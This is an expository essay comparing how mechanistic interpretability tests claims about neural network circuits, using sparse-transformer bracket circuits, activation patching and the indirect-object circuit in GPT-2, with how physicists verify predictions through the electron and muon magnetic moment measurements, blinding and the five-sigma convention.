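# How evidence about neural network mechanisms compares with experimental verification in physics

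## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what can it predict?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the function's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers over a very large set of examples until the outputs are good. Training does not produce a description of how the finished network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

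Interpretability researchers often compare their field to natural science. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who observes the weather and wants an explanation good enough to predict it, and perhaps to steer it. Physicists, though, trust a theory largely because it has correctly predicted measurements. Researchers disagree about whether descriptions of network mechanisms have earned trust in the same way, and the disagreement is about what such a description contains and what follows from it.

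### Inside a transformer

Most current work is on the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

A lookup table first turns each token into a list of numbers, often some thousands long. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms the information at one position without regard to the rest. Every component computes a new list and adds it to the one already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For a single layer,

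h′ = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h_in is the stream entering the layer and h_out the stream leaving it. Because the operation is addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the components have written so far, and a researcher can ask how much any one of them contributed.

At each position, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers from the stream, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at the current position matches each key across the text, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to write a weighted average of the values into the stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, while the values are the information itself. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear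 function to it and writes a result back.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities.

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers its parts produce while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

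### Features, circuits and a complete claim

A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In a small model they trained at OpenAI on Python code, one activation is positive when a double quotation mark opens a string and negative when a single quotation mark does.

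In ordinary models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis, superposition, is that a model holds more features than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these features. One half converts the model's activations into strengths for a long list of learned features, nearly all of them zero, and the other half rebuilds the activations from the few that remain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which one such feature sorted acceptable from unacceptable sentences more accurately than a benchmark's official labels did. However, the rebuilt activations lose a good deal of information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a list of 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a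 model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, claimed to carry out a particular task. To make circuits easier to find, Gao and colleagues forced most of their model's weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 small coding tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation.

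One of the tasks is to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. At the opening mark, the first MLP produces a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark, and a "quote type" number, which is positive for double and negative for single. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the quote type as its value, so it copies forward the kind of mark. That value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

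A complete mechanistic claim describes what each part does, in what order, and how these steps produce the output. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes prediction in its definition, requiring a mechanistic explanation to hold on new examples and be testable by intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a description can give the same outputs as the model and still get the intermediate steps wrong. Their stricter sense of faithfulness requires the steps to match too.

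### Three kinds of prediction from one circuit

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Such knowledge can support quite different kinds of prediction, and another circuit from Gao and colleagues' work provides examples of each.

The task is to close a Python list, with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. According to Gao and colleagues, who are "reasonably confident" of the account, each opening bracket switches on a detector at its own position. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends almost equally to every position so far and averages the detector over them. It writes this average into one channel of the residual stream as a signal of nesting depth. If the signal exceeds a threshold, a head in layer 4 raises the logit of the double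 closing bracket.

Because of the averaging step, the depth signal is proportional to k/n, where n is the number of tokens so far and k is the number of opening brackets among them. The correct answer depends on how many brackets are still open, not on the length of the text, so the mechanism is a shortcut that should fail in particular cases.

A mechanistic explanation can predict the effect of intervening on a network's internals. Researchers may remove a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average (ablation), or replace its activation with one from another input (activation patching). Across their tasks, Gao and colleagues found that a circuit kept working with everything outside it frozen, and that ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance. Such results show that the parts matter, but not what they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs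 a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To determine a part's role, a researcher has to derive from its supposed operation which quantities should change and which should not.

The bracket circuit provides such a test. Layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, and Gao and colleagues suspected that it only amplifies what layer 2 has written. If so, replacing layer 3's contribution with a simple linear function of layer 2's should increase the model's prediction error much less than deleting it. Deletion raised the average error by 0.004 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), and the replacement raised it by 0.0007. The guess was mostly right, though the replacement still caused a bit under a fifth of the increase that deletion did.

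A mechanism can also predict behaviour on an unseen input without any change to the model's internals. Stray opening brackets earlier in the file should raise k/n. Gao and colleagues put some in a code comment before a flat list, and the model wrongly closed the list with two brackets. A very long nested list should lower k/n, and on such lists the unpruned model wrongly chose a single bracket. The model's good score on the original task did not indicate either failure. Ordinary dense models of similar ability, which do not contain the traced circuit, also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging, or long lists may cause errors for more than one reason; the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

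Finally, a mechanism can predict a number. With k held fixed, the depth signal should fall as 1/n, so doubling the length of the text should halve it. This is a stricter test than predicting failure on long lists, because a signal that fell as the square root of 1/n would also produce such failures, though at greater lengths, and would refute the averaging account. Gao and colleagues report that the failures track the measured size of the depth signal. In principle, one could also use the height of the threshold in layer 4 to calculate the length at which the model should start to fail, with a margin of error.

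This example makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Gao and colleagues picked three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each circuit. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense models of equal ability. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a large share of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models, which are the ones people use.

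### Prediction and accommodation

The pruned bracket circuit does its task well, but this is limited evidence for the mechanism. The search procedure could switch each part of the model on or off, and it chose the settings to preserve performance on that same task. The stray-bracket failure is more independent evidence because it played no part in finding the circuit.

Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation, and they have argued for almost two centuries over whether prediction should count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins with critics who pointed out that one can always adjust a hypothesis to fit any amount of data. William Whewell answered that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Karl Popper held that a test counts only if it is risky, meaning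 that someone without the theory would have expected a result that contradicts it. He complained that Marxist history and Freudian psychoanalysis took no such risk, because their proponents could adjust the explanations afterwards to fit any outcome. He thought a theory that passed risky tests deserved tentative acceptance, but not that passing made it probable. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to research programmes, which are successions of theories that share a core. In his view, a programme progresses if each new version predicts some novel fact and at least some of these predictions come true.

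A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the idea is appealing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, lists the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand, including heads on the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, yet almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction more. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is 1 in 2^99, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method.

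The opposing view is that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was known before or after the theory was proposed. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data usually has other grounds behind it, and that those grounds make it credible. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If we draw a great many tickets and use the share of black ones to estimate the share in the urn, the draws support the estimate very well even though we derived it from them. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that time-order matters. For him, it matters whether a theory needed the evidence to fix one of its adjustable values. Astronomers knew about the odd motion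 of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, so on this view it counts fully as evidence for the theory.

The camps are closer than the quotations suggest. Many philosophers accept a weak version in which prediction matters as a sign of something else. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, for instance, point out that only someone who has seen the data can overfit a theory by tuning it to the data's accidental quirks. A circuit search leaves more room for overfitting than the urn does, because researchers can include or exclude every part and then use their own judgement to choose the labels, while the urn has one adjustable value and a well-understood model. If readers could inspect every circuit and label that the researchers tried and dropped, it might not matter whether the prediction came before the data. Readers rarely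 can, so a prediction made in advance substitutes for that inspection. A scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered is claiming more support for her theory than she has shown, which is perhaps also why Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, in *State of the field*, can expect readers to object.

### The claim that explanation has outrun testing

Critics worry that researchers have described many mechanisms in neural networks but tested few of them against precise predictions fixed before the measurement. Much of this criticism comes from inside the field. Sharkey and colleagues write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been common, and Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says a falsifiable claim requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects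 of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, and finds that many current interpretations fall short. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when familiar results take the form "this head does that", a sceptical reader cannot tell a true identification from a story fitted to noise. It proposes setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly replace a claim that fails with a weaker one.

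Some mechanistic explanations have been tested, however. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* acknowledges that causal and mechanistic work states more falsifiable hypotheses than much of the older interpretability literature. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which researchers used an explanation to construct inputs that fooled a network, or replaced part of a network with a handmade substitute based on the explanation. Understanding may not have outrun testing, either because the existing tests are stronger than the critics allow or because researchers understand the mechanisms less well than their descriptions imply.

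## How do physicists decide that a prediction has passed a test?

Critics who want interpretability researchers to fix precise predictions in advance usually have physics in mind. The most precise test in physics concerns the electron's magnetism. Gabrielse and Venanzoni explain in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) that this is the most precisely measured property of any elementary particle. It is also the most precise prediction of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity.

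### The electron's magnetic moment

An electron acts as a tiny magnet. Physicists express its strength as a pure number, g/2, which Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 puts at exactly 1. Quantum field theory adds a correction of about a tenth of a percent, because the electron also interacts with particles that appear and vanish in the space around it. The correction is mostly a series in the fine structure constant α, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism:

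g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + C₈(α/π)⁴ + C₁₀(α/π)⁵ + …

Heavier particles and the strong and weak forces also make small contributions. Julian Schwinger found in 1948 that C₂ is 1/2, which already gives g/2 ≈ 1.0011614, correct to about two parts in a million. Later coefficients take far more work to calculate, because C₈ includes 891 Feynman diagrams, each standing for a difficult integral, and C₁₀ includes 12,672. Theorists cannot choose these coefficients to suit the data. Apart from some mass ratios, α is the only important number in the series that they must take from experiment.

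Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, held a single electron in a magnetic field of about 5 tesla, in a trap cooled to a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. They measured how often the electron circles in the field (about 149 billion times a second) and how much faster its spin rotates (by about 173 million turns a second). Dividing the second frequency by the first gives 0.00116, the amount by which g/2 exceeds 1. Both frequencies are proportional to the magnetic field, so the field's strength cancels out of the ratio.

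The group worked blind, comparing its value with earlier measurements and predictions only at the end. It found g/2 = 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 0.13 parts per trillion. Little of this uncertainty comes from random scatter. One large contribution comes from the walls of the trap, which shift the circling frequency by an amount that depends on the field. Fan and colleagues measured at 11 field strengths, and the results agreed after they applied a different correction to each. The other large contribution, which is less satisfying, comes from the resonance that gives the circling frequency. It was broader than theory predicts, presumably because the field fluctuated, and the group allowed for this in the stated uncertainty.

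Prediction and measurement agree to about 1 part in 10¹². The measurement is precise enough for a test several times stricter, but the prediction depends on α, and the two most precise measurements of α, made with caesium atoms in Berkeley and rubidium atoms in Paris, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, written σ, is the usual unit of uncertainty. Random error alone should produce a discrepancy of more than 2σ about one time in twenty.) Since the correction to g/2 is roughly α/2π, changing α by one part per billion changes the prediction by about 1.2 parts per trillion. The two values of α therefore give predictions about 1.4 parts per trillion apart, ten times the uncertainty of the electron measurement. Fan and colleagues conclude that, until someone resolves the discrepancy, physicists can claim agreement only to about half the gap between the two predictions.

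Physicists can also assume the theory is correct and calculate α from the electron's measured magnetism. The result differs from the Paris value by 2.1σ and from the Berkeley value by 3.9σ. This is an excellent measurement of α, but the electron's magnetism then no longer tests the theory, because it has been used to set the theory's one important input. John Worrall's distinction between evidence that a theory predicts and evidence needed to set an adjustable value in the theory applies here.

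### The muon experiment at Fermilab

As far as anyone knows, the muon is just like an electron except that it has 207 times the mass and a lifetime of about two millionths of a second. Undiscovered particles should disturb its magnetism about 40,000 times as much as the electron's. Physicists measure the muon's magnetism a thousand times less precisely, but it is still about 40 times more sensitive to new particles. For about twenty years, the muon's measured magnetism was stronger than predicted, and many physicists hoped that new particles were the cause.

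To check, a collaboration at Fermilab, near Chicago, stored muons in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. A muon's spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two frequencies, ωₐ, is proportional to the anomaly a = (g − 2)/2. When a muon decays it emits a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to leave in the direction of the spin. The number N that the detectors count at time t therefore falls as the muons die out, and oscillates at the frequency ωₐ:

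N(t) = N₀ e^(−t/γτ) [1 + A cos(ωₐt − φ)]

Here γτ is the lifetime of the fast-moving muons, A is the size of the oscillation, and φ is its starting phase. The physicists fit a longer version of this formula to find ωₐ, measure the magnetic field with probes, and combine the two with known constants to obtain a.

The detectors' timing depended on a master clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock to a secret frequency, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) by Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues. Their longer *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz. This range spans 50 parts per million, while the disputed gap between theory and experiment was about 2 parts per million, so analysts could study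 the data for years without learning whether an analysis choice moved the answer towards the theory or away from it.

Five teams analysed the oscillation. Each team's software added a further secret offset, so the teams also could not steer their results towards one another. When they switched to a shared offset to compare results, they found and corrected minor faults in two of the seven analyses that went into the average. The outsiders revealed the clock frequency only after the collaboration had frozen every part of the calculation.

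The error budget for the last three years of data, in parts per billion, looks like this:

| Source | Shift applied to the result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter in ωₐ | – | 114 |
| Systematic error in fitting ωₐ | – | 30 |
| Electric fields acting on the muons | +347 | 27 |
| Vertical motion of the muons | +175 | 9 |
| Detector acceptance | −33 | 15 |
| Differences in lifetime between faster and slower muons | +26 | 27 |
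| Muons lost from the ring | 0 | 2 |
| Mapping and calibrating the magnetic field | – | 48 |
| Stray fields from the injection magnets | +37 | 22 |
| Stray fields from vibrating electric plates | +21 | 20 |
| Constants from other experiments | – | 22 |
| Total | +572 | 139 |

The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual uncertainties, so the largest ones account for most of it. Including the earlier data reduces the total to 127 parts per billion.

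The shifts add up to about four times the final uncertainty, so the result depends heavily on the corrections. Some of these involved awkward judgements. For the stray fields from the injection magnets, a model that left out the vacuum chamber matched the measurements better than a more realistic model that included it, and the physicists found no explanation. They used the simpler model and counted the difference between the two as uncertainty. A comparison with another kind of magnetometer disagreed by 1.7σ, and this and other cross-checks led them to add 25 parts per billion to the uncertainty. One batch of data stood out. They looked for a cause, found none, and kept the batch, although it moved the result by 24 parts per billion.

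Blinding keeps analysts from steering a result, but it does not find their mistakes. While preparing the final analysis, the collaboration found a sign error in one of its earlier corrections. Fixing it, along with two other revisions, shifted the collaboration's 2023 result by 98 parts per billion. *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Zaid, 2025) gives the systematic uncertainty of that result as 70 parts per billion. The shift was therefore larger than the collaboration's estimate of the possible error in its method, but well within the total uncertainty, most of which came from random scatter.

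### Which side was wrong?

In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists and experimenters, recommended a predicted value of 116,591,810 ± 43, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The final measured average is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. *Compatibility of the Updated $(g-2)_\mu$, $(g-2)_e$ and PADME-Favored Couplings* (2026) reports a gap of 262 ± 45, or 5.8σ, which is enough to announce a discovery by the usual standard of particle physics.

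Nobody announced a discovery, because the predicted value had changed. In May 2025, shortly before the final Fermilab result, the Initiative published a new white paper, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues' *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025). It revised the recommended value to 116,592,033 ± 62, about 0.6σ from the measured value.

The theorists had kept the Standard Model but changed how they obtained one part of the calculation, the hadronic vacuum polarization, which is the effect on the muon of short-lived particles that feel the strong force. A series like the one for the electron does not work for this effect. In 2020 they inferred it from experiments that measure how often colliding electrons and positrons turn into such particles. In 2025 they used lattice calculations, in which supercomputers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points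 in space and time. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the change raised this contribution from 6931 ± 40 to 7132 ± 61, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The new method had been controversial. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) write in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that their collaboration's lattice calculation "overturned the theoretical consensus".

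The new prediction could have been made to fit the measurement, since everyone knew roughly what the experiment had found. This is less likely than it would be for a theory with a free parameter, because a lattice calculation starts from the equations of the strong force and does not take the muon's magnetism as an input. Several groups also checked part of the calculation and agreed with one another. But the new prediction agrees with the measurement partly because it is less precise than the old one. The measurement is now 4.3 times more precise than the theory.

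No one has established what was wrong with the older method, either. Zhang (2026), in *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via $e^+e^-$ measurements*, notes that the collision experiments' results differ by far more than their published uncertainties. The disagreement between two of them, KLOE and CMD-3, reaches more than 5σ at one important energy, according to a preliminary report (2026) from a third experiment, BABAR. One proposed explanation, in *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026), is that analysts should have corrected the collision data for mixing between the photon and a particle called the rho meson. Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026), in *A New Precise Measurement of the $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ Cross Section*, have repeated a 2009 measurement with a new method, using six hidden offsets to blind the analysis. They call blinding critical because of the existing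 discrepancies. Their new value is higher than the average of the old and new values, so it moves the collision-based prediction towards the lattice one.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the input values and the other theories used in the calculation. If the predicted observation does not occur, at least one of these premises is false, but logic does not identify which. For twenty years, the exciting possibility was that the hypothesis, the Standard Model, was incomplete. The fault now seems to lie in the auxiliary assumptions about the collision data or their treatment. In principle, a prediction can also succeed when some of its premises are false, because two errors can cancel.

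Physicists can often respond to Duhem's argument by testing an auxiliary assumption separately. For instance, a planned experiment at CERN called MUonE would determine the disputed contribution in another way, by scattering muons off electrons. This takes years, and until it is done, physicists have to use their judgement about what to blame.

### Five sigma

The prediction for the electron passed its test because it differed from the measurement by less than their combined uncertainty. Physicists have no agreed threshold for a pass. A pass is stronger evidence when the uncertainty is small, because a crude measurement agrees with almost any prediction. Particle physicists do have a threshold for claiming that the established theory has failed to account for something, which is a departure of at least 5σ from its prediction.

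If the measurements follow a bell curve, random fluctuation produces an upward departure that large with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 3.5 million. This p-value is the probability of data at least so extreme if nothing new is there, and it is easily misread as the probability that nothing new is there. *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) illustrates the difference with a beam of 90% pions and 10% kaons and a detector that identifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. A particle identified as a kaon has only a 68% chance of being one, because pions are so much more common that even a 5% error rate produces many false kaons. Similarly, a surprising result may still be a fluctuation if genuine discoveries of that kind are rare enough.

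The threshold goes back to the 1960s, when physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and many of the bumps later disappeared. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons recount the history in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026). In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A fluctuation of 4σ or more has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone should produce about three a year, along with more than a hundred of 3σ. It should produce a 5σ bump only about once every 35 years. Rosenfeld also thought that physicists inflated weak bumps by making choices after looking at the data. He wrote that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn 2σ or 3σ into 4σ or 5σ. A program called GAME tested an experimenter's judgment by hiding the real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained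 no signal. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

The underlying problem is the look-elsewhere effect. Suppose that physicists search for a particle of unknown mass in 100 independent places, and no such particle exists. In any one place, the probability of an upward fluctuation of at least 3σ is 0.00135. The probability of at least one somewhere is

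1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a search covers about 100 independent locations, a 3σ fluctuation, which has a 1 in 740 chance of occurring at any one location, will turn up somewhere in about one search in eight. At 5σ, the same search would give a false alarm about once in 35,000 attempts.

Physicists call the probability of such a result at the chosen place the local p-value, and the probability of one anywhere in the search the global p-value. In a real search, neighbouring masses share data, so analysts use simulations to estimate an effective number of independent places, 𝒩. For a simple scan, the global p-value is roughly 1 + 𝒩√(π/2)·Z times the local one, where Z is the local significance in σ. In one example that Grosso and colleagues describe, 𝒩 is 5.58, which makes this factor about 36 at 5σ. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, its signal was 5.9σ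 locally and 5.1σ globally, so the global p-value was about 100 times the local one.

A signal that later disappeared was first reported in December 2015. ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both saw more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs. In their fuller analyses, the local significance was 3.9σ in ATLAS and 3.4σ in CMS. The global significance, which allows for all the other places where a bump could have appeared, was only about 2.1σ and 1.6σ. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle might explain the excess. By August 2016 each experiment had roughly four times as much new data, and the excess was gone. In keeping with the convention, both collaborations had reported the global figures and neither had claimed a discovery.

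### Reasons to trust an experiment

A significance level covers only the errors that the experimenters included in it. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at 6σ, that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable. Collecting more data with the same apparatus would not have removed that error.

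Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of experiment, has listed the strategies that physicists use to show that a result is not a product of the apparatus. They calibrate an instrument with a known signal and check that it reproduces effects they already understand. They repeat the measurement with a different kind of apparatus that is unlikely to have the same faults. They list the plausible sources of error and exclude them one by one. The Fermilab physicists used most of these strategies. They calibrated their probes against a water sample, compared two designs of magnetometer, and divided the data by magnet current and time of day to look for unexpected patterns. Interpretability researchers use comparable checks, such as running a method on a network with random weights.

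A result is hard to judge when an experiment looks for something no one has detected before, because physicists have no known example on which to test the instrument. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves. His detectors were large aluminium cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart, which seemed to vibrate at the same moments more often than expected by chance. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that these failures could not by themselves settle the matter. To know whether a detector is good, physicists must know whether it finds gravitational waves when they are there, but to know whether they are there, physicists need a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and thought that physicists had escaped it by social negotiation, since neither evidence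 nor logic forced a conclusion.

Calibration did not end the argument either. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses of energy into their detectors and showed that their way of processing the data found these pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. In answer to Collins, Franklin points out that the critics then ran Weber's own procedure on their data and still found nothing. He also cites Richard Garwin's simulation, which showed that choosing the detection threshold after seeing the data could produce an excess like Weber's. Weber also reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one at Rochester, but the two sets of recordings used different time zones, so he had compared moments four hours apart.

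Franklin has the stronger argument, mainly because of the time-zone mistake. The mistake meant that Weber's method had found an excess in data that could not contain one. That is a reason to distrust the method regardless of whether gravitational waves exist, what they look like, or how well a detector responds to them. The LIGO observatories did detect gravitational waves in 2015, but they were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to register.

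### Where physics falls short

Some physicists criticise five sigma as a uniform rule. *Discovering the Significance of $5\sigma$* (Lyons, 2013) calls it "far too blunt a tool", because searches differ in how many places they look, how surprising the effect would be and how much they depend on systematic errors. Lyons thinks it illogical to penalise an experiment that measures one quantity because others search through thousands. To provoke discussion, he suggested different thresholds for different claims: 3σ for a process that the Standard Model predicts, 5σ for the Higgs, 7σ for supersymmetric particles, and more than 8σ for faster-than-light neutrinos. Grosso, Lyons and colleagues would keep 5σ but apply it to the global significance, because the usual practice of applying it to the local significance gives searches very different margins of safety.

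A fixed threshold can also mislead when the amount of data grows, because rejecting one theory does not confirm another unless the other predicts the result. In Lyons's example, the established theory predicts 1 event on average, a rival predicts 10, and the experimenters count 10. When they run the experiment for ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100, and they count 31. Both counts are a little over 5σ above the established theory's prediction. But a count of 31 is about 100 million times more probable under the established theory than under the rival, because 31 is so far below 100.

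Adjusting the threshold does not protect against underestimated uncertainties, as the measurement of the muon's magnetic moment shows. Lyons suggested a 4σ threshold for it because the experiment measures a single quantity, so there is no look-elsewhere effect to correct for. The discrepancy reached 4.2σ in 2021, and against the 2020 prediction it would now exceed 5σ. Either threshold would have allowed a claim that now looks mistaken, because the uncertainty assigned to one input was too small. Lyons calculates that if physicists underestimate a dominant systematic error by a factor of two, an apparent 5σ effect is really 2.5σ, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000.

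Such underestimates are evidently not rare. If the stated uncertainties were right, the disagreements over α and between KLOE and CMD-3 would each have a probability of less than one in a million. At least one stated uncertainty in each pair is probably too small, even though these are among the most careful measurements in physics.

Independent confirmation is also rarer than Franklin's list might suggest. The two best measurements of the electron, from 2008 and 2022, used different apparatus at different universities, but the same research group led both. Fan and colleagues advise against averaging them, because it is hard to tell how far similar methods share errors. The Fermilab experiment reused the storage ring from the Brookhaven experiment whose result it was checking. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) describes a completely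 independent measurement planned at J-PARC in Japan. Its first phase should reach an uncertainty of about 400 parts per billion, roughly three times Fermilab's.

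## How do researchers test a mechanism by intervening on the network?

In most tests of a claimed mechanism, researchers overwrite an activation in the network, let the rest of the computation run, and see how the output changes. They can do this because every activation is a number in a computer's memory. This is close to removing one term from an electron's magnetism and measuring what is left, which physicists cannot do.

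### Patching and ablation

Activation patching starts with two prompts that are alike except for a detail that changes the answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations.
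2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one part, such as an attention head, with the activation saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that part carries information that matters to the answer. Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The share of the behaviour that the patch recovers is

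share recovered = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 3.2 in the patched run. The patch recovers (3.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.7/3.5, or about 77%, of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Repeating this for every head shows which ones matter. The percentages need not add up to 100%, because patching either of two heads that work in sequence can recover most of the behaviour.

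Ablation removes a part's contribution and does not need a second answer for comparison. Researchers can do it in several ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual level. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on one other prompt, so it is the same operation as patching.

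Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. They then divide the resulting logit difference by the full model's logit difference.

### A circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by current standards. The task is to supply the next word of a sentence that breaks off just before its indirect object. For example, the word after "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two names' logits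 was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

The model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. To test whether it does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method called path patching. The method changes what one part of the network sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes unchanged, so it can separate an attention head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

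| Class of head | Claimed role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Notes, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", does the same by attending to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the end of the text, uses this signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
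| Name mover | At the end of the text, attends to "Mary" and raises her logit |
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for several of these roles goes beyond a drop in performance. The three name movers gave the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

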